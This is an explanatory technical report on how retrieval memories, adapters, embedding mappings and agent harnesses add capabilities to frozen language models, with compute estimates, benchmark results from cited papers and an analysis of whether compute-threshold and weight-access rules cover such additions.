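# Adding capabilities to AI models without changing their weights, and whether weight-based rules cover it

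## Model weights, external components and the rules that depend on weights

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Suppose a company downloads such a file and runs the model on its own machines. At first, the model answers staff questions using what training stored in its weights. An engineer then connects it to a search over the company's documents and to tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. The model can now answer questions using last week's contracts and revise a program after a test run fails, although its weight file has not changed.

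The gain from such additions can be large. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level questions from many subjects. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 22.3 per cent without tools, while Moonshot reported 44.9 per cent with them. The gap is a rough figure because different parties ran the two tests. Training also contributed to the gain. Moonshot AI's documentation page for the model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes end-to-end training in which reasoning alternated with calls to tools. The skill of using tools was therefore already in the weights, but someone still had to supply the tools.

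Many rules for advanced AI depend on a model's weights. Some apply once training has used a set amount of computation, and others govern who may hold or copy the weights file. Connecting a document search tool to a model changes neither the amount of computation used in training nor the weights file.

### What training fixes

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numerical values, its parameters (here also called weights), arranged in a particular architecture. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the model after training, and it does not change the weights.

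Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group counts computation, uses the example of an early translation model whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers each. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, mixing in information from the other tokens, and the intermediate lists are the model's hidden states. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights stay constant throughout, but the hidden states depend on everything in the input, so attachments can work by changing what passes through the weights.

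### Counting the operations

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Two rules of thumb go back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight takes part in per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients (how the error would respond to small changes) for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. This adds about four operations per weight per token, for a total of about six.

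Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which will serve as the example from here on:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The example run would therefore need about 33,000 chip-weeks, or two to three times as many at the 30 to 50 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI gives as typical. Running the finished model takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A document search that puts 5,000 tokens in front of a question adds 7 × 10^14 FLOP of inference compute, about one nine-billionth of the training compute, and adds no training compute. The model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its total inference compute equalled its training compute.

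The formulas need two corrections. For a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts for any given token, Epoch AI counts only the active parts. Long inputs also require extra computation, because attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues treat this extra computation as small when the input is shorter than about twelve times the width of the hidden states, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192 numbers. If a component makes the input much longer than that, each token takes noticeably more computation than the formula suggests.

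### Four points of attachment

The components an outsider can attach to a model depend on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as embeddings or probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. An ordinary customer has roughly black-box access through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on the provider's servers.

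| Point of attachment | What the component does there | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Places passages, files or notes in front of the model | Ordinary use through an API |
| Embeddings or hidden states | Inserts or alters lists of numbers inside the model | The weights, or a host willing to run the change |
| Output probabilities | Adjusts the scores before software picks a token | Output probabilities, where the provider offers them |
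| Loop of actions | Carries out tool calls, returns results, stores notes | Ordinary use through an API |

The input is the easiest place to start adding capabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, lists text, images, audio and files among possible message contents, though support differs by model. A search program can run entirely on the customer's side, find relevant passages and paste them into the message, so the provider receives only a longer prompt. If the provider doesn't accept a data format, the customer has to convert the data to text first, which can lose much of the information.

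Someone with access to a model's embeddings can skip that translation. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, added audio input to a frozen two-billion-parameter model that handled text, images and video, without describing the sound in words at any stage. A separate frozen audio model processes a recording. A small trained connector of 16.4 million parameters then turns the result into 64 embeddings and writes them into the language model's input stream, at positions set aside for them.

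This route requires far more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class observing embeddings and activations as grey-box access, but changing internal states as white-box access. Training a connector this way also requires passing gradients back through the frozen layers. A developer could in principle offer all this remotely, through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Without such an arrangement, the builder of a connector needs a copy of the weights.

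At the output end, a component can compute its own probabilities for the next token and blend them with the model's. OpenAI's interface partly supports this. It can return the log-probabilities of output tokens, and it lets users add a number between -100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, where the extremes effectively ban or force a token. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can analyse log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives providers a reason to limit this access. Someone with the weights faces no such limits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, ranks weight access strictly above access to log-probabilities because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities.

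The agent harness, the program that surrounds the model, runs the loop of actions. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, and the harness runs the tool, puts the result into a new message and calls the model again. OpenAI warns that a model may produce malformed arguments or invent parameters, and it tells developers to check them in their own code before running anything. The harness therefore controls which actions are carried out. It also determines which tools exist, how many rounds to run and what to save for next time, so it does more than supply input, although one could treat the loop as a special case of input because results return to the model as text. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 Thinking stays stable over 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls. Charnock and colleagues accept that such scaffolding can change performance significantly without changing the underlying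 model, and they recommend that developers disclose how it works for the most thorough evaluations.

Most of Tuesday's changes consist of a document search and an agent harness. A developer needs only a customer account to build them, not access to the weights.

### Fine-tuning and the adapter in between

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, which changes the weights and produces a new file. Heim and Koessler put the compute it usually takes at around 1 per cent of that used in the original training run. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) classify 48 ways of adapting a trained model. They make the same distinction, separating techniques that update parameters from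 those that operate during inference by supplying context, steering the hidden states or spending more computation on searching for an answer. They consider the distinction important for rules based on compute, because only parameter updates involve anything like training.

Adapters are hard to classify as either model weights or external components. An adapter is a small set of extra trained parameters inserted beside the model's own, which stay unchanged. Tonmoy and colleagues added one at each of their model's 28 layers. Each adapter compresses the hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 384, expands it again and adds the result back in. The adapters and the connector together have 60.6 million trained parameters, about 3 per cent as many as the base model. A gate keeps the adapters switched off unless the input contains sound, and for text, images and video the outputs match those of the original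 model bit for bit. With a second adapter, for thermal images, the share of images whose matching text appeared among the top ten search results rose from 22.4 to 78.5 per cent.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, has no gate. It trains small matrices alongside the model's own, and a developer can either keep them in a separate file or merge them into the weights. Tonmoy and colleagues point out that even unmerged LoRA acts on every input, so it changes the model's behavior everywhere while leaving the original parameters intact. Afdideh and colleagues class LoRA as a parameter update, alongside full fine-tuning. Both descriptions are fair. The merged and unmerged versions compute the same thing up to rounding, but only the merged one alters the original weights, so a rule based on whether those weights changed would treat the two differently because of how the developer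 saved them.

Training an adapter uses a small amount of training compute. It skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the usual work and leaves roughly 4 FLOP per parameter per token. For the 70-billion-parameter example, training an adapter on a billion tokens would take around 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the compute used in the original run.

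### Compute thresholds and weight-access rules

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers legal duties. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, no longer in force, used 10^26; the example model falls below both. Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for compute thresholds. Research on scaling laws had found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and lower error tends to bring greater ability. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned model size and data, so duties can apply before there is a model to test. Cloud companies can verify the figure without seeing the model. A threshold also spares small firms, because by the paper's 2024 estimate 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*,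 Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) likewise say lawmakers chose the measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. Heim and Koessler considered compute only a crude proxy. They wanted thresholds to serve as an initial filter, followed by tests of the model's abilities. They advised counting only the main training run, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and re-measuring it each time would be impractical. Their design therefore left additions to a finished model to the tests. The filter was once very selective but is becoming less so. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects that around 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027.

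Weight-access rules govern who may hold, copy or export the weights file. The file contains the product of the whole training run, and a thief would pay only to store it. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters or logs, fine-tune it, and attach components at all four points, and the developer cannot take it back. While the file stays on the developer's servers, the developer sets the terms of use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Moonshot AI could not impose such an arrangement on people who download *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion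 parameters. Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators deeper access, but even for these trusted outsiders they list theft of the weights as a risk and recommend interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers. The American order combined the two kinds of control by requiring companies above its compute threshold to report how they protected their weights.

Adding a memory, a connector or a harness to the example model leaves its training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or raises it slightly if the component needs training, and the weight file stays where it was. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability is moving to this stage after training, into tools, persistent memory and longer computation at inference, and finds that the thresholds it surveys attach no obligation to it. How serious that gap is depends on how much ability an addition brings and whether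 a given law has another provision that applies. The questions for each rule are therefore whether adding a component to a frozen model changes anything the rule measures or restricts and, if not, whether the system can now do something the rule was meant to catch.

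## Retrieval memories attached to a language model

A retrieval memory is a store of text or embeddings that a program searches while a language model runs. Some memories change the model's word probabilities directly, which requires access to its hidden states, and others only add passages to the prompt.

### Looking up the next word

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. A trained model processes a collection of text once, and at every position a program saves the model's hidden state and the word that came next. In the main experiment, each hidden state was a list of 1,024 numbers from the last layer, and the store held 103 million of these pairs.

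When the model later processes a new text, the program takes the current hidden state and finds the stored states closest to it, 1,024 of them in the experiment. Each neighbour adds weight to the word that followed it. The weight is exp(−d), where d is the squared distance, so close matches count for much more than distant ones. Dividing each word's weight by the total gives the memory's prediction, and the program mixes this with the model's own:

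p = L × p_memory + (1 − L) × p_model

L is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder tunes on separate text. Suppose a sentence begins "The contract with the shipping firm ends in", and the search returns three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The word "June" followed the two closer ones and "March" followed the third. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so "June" gets 0.503 out of 0.553, or 91 per cent. With invented probabilities for the model and L at 0.25, the mixture is:

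| Next word | Model | Memory | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| March | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| December | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All others together | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |

The model alone would have picked "March", and the store changes the choice to "June". However, at this value of L, even a memory that puts all its weight on one word cannot change the choice to that word if another word leads it by more than a third in the model's own probabilities.

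Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that follow. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely words. On Wikitext-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the store cut the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12, which means the correct word received about 16 per cent more probability on average (a geometric average). The store contained only the model's own training text, so the improvement required no new information.

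Khandelwal and colleagues also compared storing text with training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and the same design trained on about 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. When they gave the first model a store built from the 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, better than training on all of the text. A store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to outperform the model trained on all 3 billion. The comparison somewhat favours the store, because for the larger training run they adjusted only the number of training steps and kept the model small. A store was a weaker substitute for training when the text was of a different kind from the model's training data. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books. Adding a store of books reduced this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

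The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classes such a store as explicit memory because it lies outside the model's own computation and persists between uses. The store still depends closely on one model, since another model's hidden states would not match the saved ones. It is also large because it has an entry for every token. *MLP Memory* (2025), which presents a small network trained to imitate the search, reports that the Wikitext-103 store takes nearly 500 gigabytes even for the smallest version of GPT-2.

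### Putting passages in the prompt

Text retrieval, better known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, retrieves passages of text rather than hidden states. A program splits the documents into passages, often 256 words long, and a small separate model called an encoder turns each passage into one embedding. The encoder also embeds each question. The program then finds the few passages whose embeddings best match the question's and pastes them in front of the question. The store can hold company files, notes that an agent wrote for itself, or material that a developer deliberately kept out of the weights.

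Shao, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* that adding a retrieval memory requires only black-box access to the main model. The same index works with any main model, so a company that changes its AI provider can keep it.

Retrieval does not even require an encoder. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores passages by the words they share with the question. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared retrieval methods on a simulated company archive of 511,959 documents, varying how much of the archive they had to search. The ranking of the methods changed as the amount searched grew, and BM25 was ahead on the full 601 million tokens, where the gap reached nearly 20 points. Tests on a few thousand documents may therefore be a poor guide to which method suits a large organisation.

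### What a larger store adds

Shao and colleagues built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and encyclopaedias, and attached it to several open models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 improved from 64.1 to 77.0 per cent on TriviaQA, and from 26.6 to 34.6 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. With a store of under 100 billion tokens, it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on both sets. With a store attached, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model matched one twelve times its size.

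The gains were smaller on exams that require more than recall. Llama-2's score rose from 45.8 to 49.3 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and from 36.6 to 39.4 per cent on medical exam questions. On these tests a small model with the store did not outscore a larger one without it. The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Wikipedia alone gave the same 34.6 per cent on Natural Questions as the full store, because the test's reference answers come from Wikipedia.

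Performance kept rising up to the full 1.4 trillion tokens, which suggested that a bigger store would always help. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this under tighter control in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what text each had seen. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91 per cent of the largest gain they observed. For their biggest model, that is 3 billion tokens, less than a four-hundredth of the 1.4 trillion-token store. The two results are compatible because the gains Singh and colleagues measured grow roughly with the logarithm of the store's size. Each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, so performance can keep rising long after most of the practical benefit has been reached. They did not test models above 3 billion parameters.

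Their other main result was that, for models of 728 million parameters and up, stores filled only with text from the model's own training data gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from unseen text. Retrieval therefore works mainly by giving a model better access to information from its training data, as in the Wikitext-103 experiment. Checking whether a store contains anything new is a poor way to predict how much it will improve the model.

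Whether small or large models benefit more depends on the measure. In the same study, smaller and less trained models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, but on multiple-choice tests, larger and better trained models gained more in how often they chose the right answer. The second measure matters more for judging what a system can do, and it gives no reason to expect that retrieval memories help only weak models.

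### MeMo: a second model as the memory

*MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the searchable store with a second language model. This memory model learns the documents through ordinary fine-tuning, then answers the main model's questions about them. Only the memory model's weights change; the main model stays frozen. The two models exchange only text, so the main model can be a closed one behind an API. *Memorilla* (2026) also keeps the main model frozen, but it writes its memories into the input as embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals.

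Most of the work lies in preparing the training data. A generator model, here the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, turns the documents into question-and-answer pairs in five steps:

1. It extracts the facts that each passage states and others that follow from them.
2. It merges related pairs into questions that cover several facts.
3. It checks that each pair makes sense without the passage, and rewrites or discards those that do not.
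4. It writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name, because models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other.
5. It compares related documents and writes questions that draw on more than one of them.

Each of the three test collections yielded about 660,000 to 1.64 million pairs. The memory model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the main tests, trains on these pairs without the documents.

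At run time, the main model breaks a question into parts. If a user asks which supplier with an expiring contract also had a safety complaint, the main model can query the memory about contracts and complaints separately. It can then use up to seven rounds of queries to narrow the candidates to one supplier, and up to eight more to collect details. The memory's replies are short, and their length does not depend on the size of the collection. Querying in rounds contributes much of the system's accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that each need several documents, the system scored 54.2 per cent with rounds and 32.6 per cent when the main model had to send all its queries at once.

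The other two tests were NarrativeQA, with questions about whole books and film scripts, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Right documents" means the researchers gave the main model exactly the documents it needed.

| Test | Main model | No documents | Best retrieval system | MeMo | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
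| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 56.1 | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini-3-Flash | 1.3 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| NarrativeQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 5.4 | 21.4 | 26.9 | 51.4 |
| NarrativeQA | Gemini-3-Flash | 26.6 | 26.6 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-32B | 17.0 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 62.8 |
| MuSiQue | Gemini-3-Flash | 41.8 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 73.0 |

To test whether a memory still works when its main model is replaced, Quek and colleagues trained each memory once, then swapped Qwen for Google's closed Gemini-3-Flash without further training. Accuracy rose by about 12 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 27 on NarrativeQA and 12 on MuSiQue. Part of the gain on NarrativeQA and MuSiQue came from Gemini's own knowledge, since without any documents it scored 21 and 25 points above Qwen. On MuSiQue, the memory added less to Gemini than to Qwen. BrowseComp-Plus is the cleanest test of the swap because neither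 model could answer its questions unaided. There the memory added 54 points to Qwen's accuracy and 65 to Gemini's, so the stronger model made better use of the same memory.

MeMo's advantage over retrieval is less certain than it appears in the table. In the fifth step, the generator looked for connections within groups of related documents. For BrowseComp-Plus and MuSiQue, each group consisted of the documents attached to one test question. The generator was not given the question, but the groups were a hint about which documents belonged together, while the retrieval systems had to find those documents among thousands. NarrativeQA doesn't have this problem because its groups were parts of the same book. MeMo's lead was also largest on NarrativeQA, where retrieval gave Gemini no advantage over having no documents.

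The researchers also tested robustness by adding one irrelevant document for every relevant one. On BrowseComp-Plus with Qwen, the best retrieval system, HippoRAG2, which links facts in a graph, fell from 62.3 to 56.1 per cent. MeMo went from 53.7 to 54.2 per cent, still slightly behind. On MuSiQue, HippoRAG2 lost 5.2 points and MeMo lost 1.8. With two irrelevant documents for every relevant one, HippoRAG2's loss on BrowseComp-Plus grew to 11.6 points. VentureBeat compared that figure with MeMo's loss of under 2 points, but Quek and colleagues tested MeMo only at the lower noise level. They couldn't use all the irrelevant documents available because the fifth step takes much more computation as groups grow.

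The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For the 3,541 documents of BrowseComp-Plus, generating the pairs took about 240 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips, and training the memory took another 180. Updating the memory is also hard. The researchers trained separate memories on two halves of the NarrativeQA data and merged their weights, which took a third less computation than retraining on everything. Merging lowered accuracy from 53.6 to 34.5 per cent with Gemini and from 26.9 to 15.8 per cent with Qwen. The Qwen result was below two of the retrieval systems, although the paper describes the merged memory as better than all of them. The team told VentureBeat that ordinary retrieval is preferable when an answer sits in a single document, and MeMo when the answer has to come from many scattered passages.

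A trained memory is also harder to inspect than a text store. An auditor can search a folder of documents for dangerous material, but has to question a memory model and may miss something by not asking the right questions. Quek and colleagues acknowledge that their method obscures where an answer came from and that someone could use it to load harmful content at scale.

### Facts and reasoning

Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on other tasks, so the early results raised the hope that a good store could make up for poor training data. Geng, Zhao and Rush tested this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) by adding kNN-LM to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on text similar to its contents. The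 stores also slightly improved performance on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

Reasoning did not improve. Llama-2 solved 14.8 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test on its own, 12.1 per cent with the general store and 13.5 per cent with the textbooks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia passages, it scored 22.7 per cent on its own and 22.5 per cent with the general store, even though that store contained Wikipedia text. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM harms reasoning. However, most of the differences are small and scores rose on a few tests, so it is safer to conclude only that kNN-LM did not improve reasoning.

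They then ran an experiment in which the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. Llama-3's score rose from 25.1 to 49.9 per cent on HotpotQA and from 23.6 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions. Even so, the system got about half the questions wrong. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* but never combined the two conditions, because each lookup matches one context and returns one next word. The mixing formula also explains some of the failures. Geng and colleagues set L no higher than 0.3, and at that value a correct neighbour cannot outweigh a wrong word if the language model rates that word's probability more than 0.43 above the correct word's.

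Even the store's benefit for rare facts is in doubt. Khandelwal and colleagues inspected examples by hand and thought the store helped most with names and other rare patterns. Later research, summarised in *kNNProxy* (2026), found that the gains were concentrated on frequent tokens and that rare ones benefited little.

Text retrieval has an advantage here because the main model receives whole passages and can combine them as it reads, if it is capable enough. In the trillion-token study, the Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU regardless of the store's size, while the OLMo models, which had better training data, improved. Shao and colleagues also suspected that their store lacked the right material, such as textbooks.

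Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, followed up that suspicion and produced the strongest evidence against a facts-only limit. They filtered web pages heavily, added educational texts, mathematics and academic papers, and arrived at a store of 380 billion words. The tests were MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question, competition problems from a set called MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to resist web searches. Scores are in per cent:

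| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With store | Llama 3.3 70B alone | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |

A gain of 9 points on competition mathematics is hard to explain as better recall of isolated facts. The gain seems to depend on the kind of text, since mathematical web pages and proofs alone raised the smaller model's MATH score to 52.7, while most other single sources barely changed it. A worked solution to a similar problem gives the model a method to follow, though not a general ability to reason. The researchers removed passages that closely matched the test questions, but reworded versions could have escaped the filter.

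The table also shows that the store closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small and the large model on MMLU Pro, but only about a third on MATH and less than a tenth on GPQA physics. The large model is also slightly newer, so size does not explain the whole gap. The store lowered all three of the large model's GPQA scores. But Lyu and colleagues also tested QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and with a store its score on a selected subset of GPQA rose from 58.1 to 63.1 per cent, a difference of about ten questions. Stores can help capable models on hard problems, but the gains are smaller and less consistent than on factual questions. Singh and colleagues likewise found that better search queries helped on knowledge-heavy tasks and made little difference on others.

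MeMo avoids part of the limit by combining some information from different documents in advance. Its generator writes questions that link two documents, which the memory can then answer by recall. In a test with a smaller memory model, removing the step that creates these links cut accuracy on MuSiQue from 42.9 to 24.2 per cent. However, this also removed four-fifths of the training pairs, so the effect of the links alone is unclear.

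The limit applies to stores, but not to every component outside the weights. *INTACT* (2026) describes a small trained encoder that stores no documents. It reads a frozen model's hidden states and reproduces the effect of the model's early written reasoning steps. It improved accuracy on all four models tested. An encoder trained on mathematics, science and code also helped on commonsense questions, which were outside its training data.

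### What an index costs

To build an index for text retrieval, the encoder has to process every token in the collection once. Shao and colleagues therefore apply the formula for inference compute to the encoder. Theirs had 177 million parameters, and two with 110 million performed about as well in a smaller comparison. For 10^12 tokens and an encoder of the smaller size:

2 × (1.1 × 10^8) × 10^12 = 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

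A single A100 chip could index the trillion tokens in a little over a week at full speed, or in two to four weeks at typical utilisation. Indexing takes about 1/29,000 of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter example model. Training that model on the same tokens would take another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,900 times as much as indexing them.

A kNN-LM store would take much more compute to build, because the main model has to process the text. For the example model, that takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train on the same text. Storage would be a bigger obstacle. With 8,192 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, a trillion entries would fill 16 petabytes before compression. By comparison, the store that Lyu and colleagues built holds 1.9 billion passages, whose embeddings take up only 5.4 terabytes. Compression reduced its search index to 456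 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one large server.

An H200 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so the 420 chip-hours MeMo used for BrowseComp-Plus amount to no more than 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is still a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the example model, but it covers only about 25 million tokens of documents. A regulator who wanted to count it would also have to decide which model it belongs to, since part of it went into running the generator and the rest into training the memory. Indexing for ordinary text retrieval does not raise that question, because it involves no training and changes no model's weights.

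## Mappings that feed images and stored knowledge into a frozen model

Most retrieval memories give a language model more text. An embedding mapping instead turns other data into embeddings. It is a small learned function, like the connector that gave a frozen model audio input. Such a mapping lets a model trained only on text answer questions about a photograph without changing any of the model's weights.

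### Training an image encoder through frozen weights

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes Frozen, a system that feeds images into a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on web text. A network called an image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. A linear layer then converts that list into two embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the same size as the model's word embeddings. The language model receives the two embeddings as if they were the opening words of a passage.

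The encoder began with random weights, so its first embeddings carried no useful information. Training used about three million captioned images. For each image, the language model received the two embeddings and predicted the caption token by token. A program measured the error and worked backwards through the model's 32 layers to calculate how a small change in each number of the two embeddings would affect the error. It then continued the calculation into the encoder and adjusted the encoder's weights. The calculation used the language model's frozen weights only as fixed multipliers.

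In a toy version with one weight in each part, the encoder multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5, and the frozen model multiplies the result by 3. The output is 3 and the target is 6, so the squared error is 9. The gradient at the output is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. Multiplying by the frozen weight gives −18 at the embedding, and multiplying that by the encoder's input gives −36 for the encoder's weight. Subtracting one hundredth of this gradient raises the encoder's weight to 0.86. The output becomes 5.16 and the squared error falls to 0.71, while the frozen weight is still 3.

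Although it had trained only on captions, the system could also answer questions, and it improved when the prompt contained worked examples. VQAv2 consists of questions about photographs, and OKVQA's questions also require outside knowledge. Scores are in per cent:

| System | VQAv2, no examples | VQAv2, four examples | OKVQA, no examples | OKVQA, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
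| Same, with blacked-out images | 26.2 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Language model fine-tuned too | 24.0 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Everything trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |

The blacked-out version shows how many answers a model can guess from the wording of the questions. Frozen did use the images, but only weakly, since they added only about 5 points on VQAv2 with four examples. (The blacked-out version's zero on OKVQA is probably a fluke, since it scored 7.2 with one example.) Systems trained on the tests' own data did far better, scoring 73.8 per cent on VQAv2 and 39.4 on OKVQA.

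Fine-tuning the language model made the results worse. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small number of captions compared with the text the model had originally trained on. Much of the system's knowledge came from that text. The captions had general words such as "person" in place of proper names, but the system could still name the Wright brothers when shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it. Replacing the language model with a smaller one of 400 million parameters reduced the four-example score on OKVQA from 12.6 to 6.6 per cent.

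The system could also learn new words to a limited extent. The researchers showed it pictures of two kinds of object labelled with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name the object in another picture. After seeing five pictures of each kind, it was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did no better than chance when there were five kinds of object.

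### Training only a linear layer

Frozen's encoder learned from errors passed back through the language model, so it could adapt to that model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) instead froze both an already trained image encoder and GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a linear layer between them. A linear layer multiplies its input by a fixed table of numbers. It can rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's output, but it has little power to recognise anything itself. The largest table had about 12.6 million entries, or 0.2 per cent of GPT-J's parameter count.

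They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, NF-ResNet-50 to sort images into named classes, and BEIT only to fill in hidden parts of images. The caption score in the table is higher for captions with accurate, informative words, and the other columns are percentages.

| Image encoder | Caption score | Questions, four examples | Animal named correctly |
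|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 40.3 | 59 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 28.5 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 5.0 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| No image | not applicable | 37.0 | not applicable |

CLIP improved accuracy on questions by only 3 points on average over the text model working without an image, but the effect varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 10.2 to 63.6 per cent on questions beginning "what animal is" and fell from 33.6 to 23.3 per cent on "how many" questions, so the mapping conveyed what was in a picture much better than how many there were.

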